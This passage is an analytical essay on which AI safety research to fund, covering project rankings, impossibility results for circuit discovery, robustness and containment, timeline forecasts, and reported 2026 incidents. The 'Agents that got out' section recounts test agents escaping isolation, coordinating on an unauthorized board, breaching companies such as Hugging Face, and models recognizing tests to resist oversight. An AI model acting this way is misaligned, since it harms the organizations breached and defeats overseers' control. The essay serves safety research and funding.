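Confidential computing is about five times as important as the collection of guidance, but the collection is more than 90 times as cost-effective. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the combined penalty for effort and existing work, which is about 4 for the collection and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. Only one project, the auditing protocols, made the top ten on both measures.

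*Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), Irregular's announcement of the paper, describes the cost-effective projects as shared foundations that the field lacks. The most important projects tend to need large-scale action by governments and other institutions, or deep technical research. A small funder could pay for a collection of guidance within a year. This might be an excellent first purchase, but it can't replace the expensive hardware and might leave nearly all of the problem unsolved.

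The rules for agents and the proofs both scored 0.03, which seems to conflict with the earlier survey on control, but the two surveys assessed different projects. Proving that a system can't take a certain action is much harder than building a monitor that catches most attempts. The formula also lowers the scores of popular fields, which the earlier scoring didn't do. Both surveys found confidential computing very important and hard to achieve, and because they used different methods, this is somewhat stronger evidence than either result alone.

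A few enthusiastic raters can shift the importance scores considerably. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. In a panel of ten, seven ratings of 4 and three of 5 average 37. If one person changes a 4 to a 5, the average rises to 46, which would move a project from eighth place to a tie for third on the published list.

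The paper discloses in detail that Irregular has a commercial interest in the results. The company sells attack tests, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. Auditing protocols and specifications for attack tests ranked second and third on cost-effectiveness, and both could expand Irregular's market. Its staff helped design the method and draw up the first list of projects. Another author co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

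The ranking may still be right. Workshop participants rated importance, a separate group rated effort, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. But the choice of what to list can affect the outcome before anyone votes, and so can the count of existing efforts. The results would be more convincing if a group with no stake in them repeated the exercise.

A larger survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about risks rather than research. They thought that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they thought five would still be above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The results don't show whether monitors, interpretability or better locks would reduce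 the risks most. One expert doubted that technical measures alone could reverse the concentration of power.

### Circuits that are hard to find

Mathematical proofs, unlike surveys of what specialists expect, can show that some goals are impossible whatever the budget. Transparency, security and control each have at least one well-known result of this kind.

For transparency, the result is about circuits. Mechanistic interpretability often relies on the hypothesis that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for a particular ability. To find one, a researcher might look for the smallest set of units that still gives the right answer when the rest are switched off. Testing every set quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. A network with 20 units has about a million possible sets, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable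 universe.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that, for many versions of the problem on simple layered networks, even a cleverer method probably can't avoid this explosion. A fast method that always found the right circuit could also solve a huge family of other problems that computer scientists have failed to solve quickly for decades. The proof relies on the standard but unproven assumption that no fast method exists for that family.

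Better access to the network doesn't help. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported in an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, that the difficulty remains even if researchers remove many of the other obstacles to understanding a network. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee an answer close to the right one. But some more modest questions about circuits can be solved quickly. Work also continues on automatic methods with proven guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

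### The size that smooth fitting requires

For adversarial robustness, *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a lower limit on the size of a model. It measures smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the output has to move by 1 to turn "stop sign" into "speed limit". If L is 2, an attacker has to change the photograph by at least 0.5. If L is 100, a change of 0.01 might be enough.

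Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in each and p the number of adjustable numbers in the model. For a model that fits noisy training data closely, and leaving out minor factors,

L ≥ c × √(nd/p)

where c is a constant. Take 50,000 small colour pictures with 3,072 values each. A model can fit n examples with about n adjustable numbers, which is 50,000 here, but L is then at least √3,072 × c, or about 55c. To bring the limit down to c, the model needs d times as many, or about 154 million.

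The result assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which roughly means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of the data. A bell curve in many dimensions has this property. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the isoperimetry condition in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* and proved a weaker limit, √(n/p), for any data within a bounded range.

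They also found that any function that fits the data has an L of at least about n^(1/d), however large the model. For a million examples with two values each, this minimum is 1,000, because the examples are so close together that the function has to change sharply between noisy neighbours. For the 50,000 pictures it is barely more than 1, so it hardly matters. Others have since extended the original result to common ways of training classifiers, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

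The law gives a minimum size, which may not be sufficient. A model with 154 million weights can still be easy to fool, and the proof doesn't show how to train one that isn't.

### Why no program can check every program

The result about control sounds the most discouraging. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no checker can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people, and block only the harmful ones. The proof uses Turing's result that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

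1. Suppose the checker exists, always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program and write a new one that first runs the old program in isolation and then, if it finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if the old one finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether the old one finishes. No procedure can do that for every program, so the checker can't exist.

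The proof assumes that the AI system can run any program that a computer with unlimited memory could run, and that its input can be as complicated as the world. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligent system couldn't be restricted in this way and still help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

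That argument is weaker than the proof. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a company can use a checker that blocks any program it can't approve. This would stop some harmless programs, which costs money but endangers no one. The company can also end each run after an hour, so it doesn't need to know whether the program would have finished. Most control research is about checking an agent's actions one at a time as it works, which the theorem does not rule out.

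### Worst cases and the cases people meet

These proofs are about guarantees that must hold in every case. Delivery companies face a similar limit, because finding the shortest route through many addresses is hard in the worst case. They can still plan their routes, since a route 2% longer than the shortest is good enough and real addresses aren't chosen to make the problem hard.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. Their example unintentionally shows that people can solve part of a problem that has no general solution. No general method can identify every busy beaver, and in 2016 about 40 programs in the five-state class had still resisted analysis. By 2024, an online collaboration had settled the whole class.

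Researchers can also make the problem easier by training networks whose circuits are easier to find, or by writing software so that a proof is possible, as the programmers of seL4 did. The circuit result still gives funders a reason to doubt any proposal to find the exact smallest circuit in every large model, but it doesn't conflict with a proposal to find useful circuits in one model and test them by experiment.

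Worst cases deserve more weight when someone is looking for them, as attackers do and a deceptive AI system might. Before paying for a method that works on 99% of ordinary cases, a funder should have someone spend a few weeks trying to find cases where it fails.

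## Which aim is most urgent

How urgent a research project is depends on when people will need its result and how long the result takes to get. Together these give the latest date on which work can start:

latest start = date needed − time required

A project that takes four years and has to finish by mid-2028 should have begun in mid-2024. If nobody needs the result until 2050, the same project can begin in 2046. Two funders who agree about how important and tractable the project is can therefore disagree about whether to fund it this year if they expect the result to be needed at different times.

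Delay does the most damage to a project that would otherwise finish just in time. A project that has missed its latest start date isn't necessarily the most urgent. If it will miss the mid-2028 deadline whether it begins now or in a year, waiting makes no difference to meeting that deadline.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Early work may therefore address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. For example, a decade spent on verifying the modular agents that Russell and colleagues had in mind in their 2015 list of research aims would have been of limited use for today's large networks. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might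 plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

He also gave four reasons to start early. Steering a field away from a mistake does more good the sooner it happens, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. An hour spent recruiting others may lead to many more hours of work later. Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning each stage has to finish before the next can begin. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

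These reasons affect the three aims differently. Nearsightedness is a bigger problem for interpretability tools that suit only one model design than for measures against theft, since spies will want to copy files in any decade. Serial depth matters most for secure chips and buildings. Training people early also matters for security, if experienced people are as scarce as some in the field think.

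Ord recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on steering and building up the field, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. That decade ended in 2024. At the time of his recommendation, the median expert in one survey gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Companies now use the kind of agents that control researchers worry about, so nearsightedness is a weak reason to put off work on those agents, though it is still a good reason for caution about research on systems far more capable than today's.

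### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's forecasts of when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Forecasts that change this much in three months are a poor basis for planning a four-year project.

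In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median was 2050 for AI experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The institute's definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median forecast made 80% likely. They would be later still if they included the chance that it doesn't.

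Forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 can both be right, since AI might write excellent software long before it can do every lawyer's or manager's job. But forecasters also disagree. In March 2026, before his latest revision, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030.

Other forecasts fall in between. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The respondents' median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned.

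| Forecaster | Event | Median date | Latest start for a four-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2024 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2026 |
| National security practitioners | Human-level AI in all domains | 2032 | 2028 |
| Ord | AI that transforms the world | 2038 | 2034 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 2043 |
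| AI experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2046 |

In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had become slightly shorter. They now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the effect of any pause or new law. One method starts from how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now doubles their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

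log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives about May 2028. But Kokotajlo treats 1.04 times normal speed as roughly the lowest plausible figure for today. Starting from that figure, the gain has to double almost nine times, which takes about 44 months and moves the date to spring 2030. The forecast therefore depends heavily on today's speedup, which nobody has measured well. Two other methods gave similar dates, which offers some reassurance, but the same people chose the inputs for all three.

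### What a year's delay costs

Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had a wide range in March. He gave AI that matches top experts a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

On those figures, a project that produces results by January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time, and one that produces results by January 2033 has a 37% chance. The slower project is still the better choice if it would do more than about twice as much good.

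If a project is delayed by a year, the AI may arrive during that year, before the project is finished. If the chance of arrival is spread evenly within each term, the delay lowers the quick project's chance of finishing in time by about 9 percentage points, or 12% of its expected value. The slow project's chance falls by about 3 points, or 9% of its expected value. So even on a forecast of fairly early arrival, slow research loses nearly as large a share of its value from a year's delay as quick research does. This assumes that a late result is worth nothing, which is too pessimistic for most research.

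Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so by his estimate a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks governments, civil society and academics do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may be giving that possibility too much weight. AI Forge's one-year awards fit his advice to governments. A private funder that already funds many short safety projects might do better to add a few long ones.

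### Agents that got out

These forecasts concern future systems, but some need for control already exists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

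METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The UK's AI Security Institute published a security incident report on 4 August. Two days later, WIRED reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also escaped containment.

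OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that a House subcommittee asked the company for a briefing, and that a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. In August, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers from frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

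The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during hacking tests, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that books appointments. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what instructions the agents had, because a badly written test can produce behaviour that looks like a model's own initiative. But a company has more control over its own test environment than over most places where customers use its agents. If agents can leave the test environment without the company noticing, the company has little reason to trust the limits it sets on agents in customers' hands.

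### Research or better practice

An AI incident shows that something failed, but it doesn't show that control research should come first, because the remedy may be to apply methods that already exist. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. It adds that better methods won't be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them and are accountable when they don't.

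Anthropic's incidents seem to fit this description. A company doesn't need a new theory to check that a test environment is configured correctly before putting a capable hacking agent in it. It can review its test settings this week, while a university grant awarded this autumn would probably produce its first results in late 2027. An outside audit or a legal duty would be a more direct way than a grant to make sure the company does this review.

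The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The Singapore report followed a meeting in May and came out in July, so its remark about recent incidents probably doesn't cover this one. Its companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its job requires. Practical tools already exist for some of the principles, but the institute says much about groups of agents still needs research. Keeping 1,200 agents apart is mostly security engineering, but recognizing from tens of thousands of messages that they have begun to work together is a newer problem. A research funder could reasonably pay for work on it now.

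Known incidents are also a biased guide to priorities, because they include only the failures that somebody noticed. If an AI system breaks into another company's computers, the victim complains. Theft of a model's weights is easier to miss because the spy copies them and leaves the original in place, and auditors may not notice that a model has deceived them. A funder who follows the news will therefore tend to favour control over interpretability or protection against theft, even if all three fail equally often.

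### Cyber-attacks and stolen models

Security against cyber-attacks has become more urgent for everyone who runs software. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that new AI models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This helps defenders when they find and repair the flaws before attackers can exploit them.

Forty-two people answered the optional cybersecurity section of the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Of these, 92% thought that today's agents could discover software vulnerabilities on their own, and 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defence, but 57% expected attackers to have the advantage in the near term. Respondents mostly thought the danger was that AI would exploit existing weaknesses faster and more often, especially at places such as small water and power utilities.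 The urgent task for those utilities is to install patches.

AI companies' own defences are also behind. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to write, the leading company had reached RAND's third security level by this point. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that level, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents, though it says their protection of model weights alone may be better.

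There is much less public evidence of stolen models than of agents breaking out. RAND counted one or two leaks, and as far as the published summaries show, none of the incidents above involved a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only weakly reassuring, because such a theft could easily go unnoticed or be kept secret.

How much a theft matters also depends on when it happens. Open-weight models are at most about a year behind the best closed ones, so a thief who copies a closed model today gains only months over waiting for an open-weight equivalent. Those months might matter little now, but a great deal once AI can speed up its own development. The gap could also widen if companies stop releasing the weights of their most dangerous models.

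This makes the time around the arrival of an automated coder a natural deadline for protecting weights. If Kokotajlo's median is right, the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029 could fall anywhere from just in time to 18 months late. If Lifland's is right, the target leaves at least six months to spare. The strongest case for funding now is therefore for chips and buildings, the slowest parts of the work.

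### What changed in the past year

The 2026 Singapore Consensus names three research priorities that recent developments have made critical. The first is preventing and withstanding misuse, after a steep rise in AI-enabled cyber-attacks and fake sexual images. Some models now outscore PhD-level experts on certain biological and chemical tests, and people can consistently get around their safeguards. The second is the safety of open-weight models, which are now nearly as capable as the best closed ones. The third is testing and controlling AI systems that resist oversight, for example by recognizing tests.

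The first two priorities are mainly about security in the sense of protecting people from misuse, with resilience as a backup. The third calls for both control and transparency, because if a model can recognize a test, evaluators may also need evidence from inside the model. Protecting weights from theft is not among the three. The scientists chose these priorities because of what had changed, so such a list could easily omit a danger that was already severe and stayed the same.

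Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people in national security just before the summer's incidents became public. They invited 350 people and collected 111 responses between 30 April and 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

When asked to rank the top three threats from AI to national security, 72% of the practitioners included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual ceding of human agency to AI were each included by 39%. This ranking favours work against misuse, but the practitioners also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

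In the cybersecurity section, no respondents were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. Some 28% were somewhat confident, 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The 48% response is the most useful for a funder because it implies that good design can help operators regain control.

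The survey had no question about which research aim should come first. The closest one was about how well different measures would reduce catastrophic risk. Respondents rated model testing and evaluation highest, with 74% giving it 4 or 5 out of 5 according to the detailed results, or 79% according to the summary. Technical safeguards were close behind. But respondents most often chose speed of response (59%) and legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) as the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. More research would do little to fix either unless agencies also changed how they work.

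The researchers recruited officials through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people already worried about AI may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has campaigned to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The results are still useful evidence that concern about control predates the Hugging Face attack, but they can't show how much the attack increased it.

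### Whether readable reasoning is a closing window

Some transparency research will take longer than the rest. The scan that Amodei expects by 2030 to 2035 would arrive after both forecasters' median dates for an automated coder, or at best around Lifland's. A funder who expects the coder in 2028 can't count on the scan being ready. The scan is still worth funding if the coder could arrive over a wider range of dates, and a year's delay would then reduce its value by about the same proportion as it would reduce the value of quicker work.

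Research on models' written reasoning is the most time-sensitive. People can read this reasoning today, but OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra suggests they may not be able to rely on it for long. The usual reason for waiting, that researchers will understand the problem better later, is weak here because they may have less to study by then.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, and offered a view of why they attacked. If investigators lost access to agents' reasoning and could read only the commands they ran, it would be harder to tell whether the agents were trying to understand a scoring system or to steal the answers, which would need different fixes.

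Some research should therefore happen while the reasoning is still fairly readable. Researchers could compare what models write with what interpretability tools find inside them on the same tasks. Later, when the writing is less informative, they would have a better idea of which tools to trust. Written reasoning is an imperfect standard for checking these tools, but it will be a worse one if researchers wait. They could also measure which training methods make reasoning harder to follow, and how much performance a developer would give up by avoiding them. Both projects could produce useful results within a year.

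A developer can also choose to keep a model's reasoning readable by avoiding training methods that it knows make reasoning unreadable, though competition may make that difficult. The research would show developers and regulators what they were giving up and whether a shared rule would be worth having.

Disclosure needs even less time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the incident reports varied in detail and rigour, and ask what a standard form should contain. A small group could draft one in a few months without any scientific advance. The form would help outsiders work out whether the next incident came from a careless test, a missing security measure or a model that pursued a goal nobody gave it. Only some of these causes call for new research funding.
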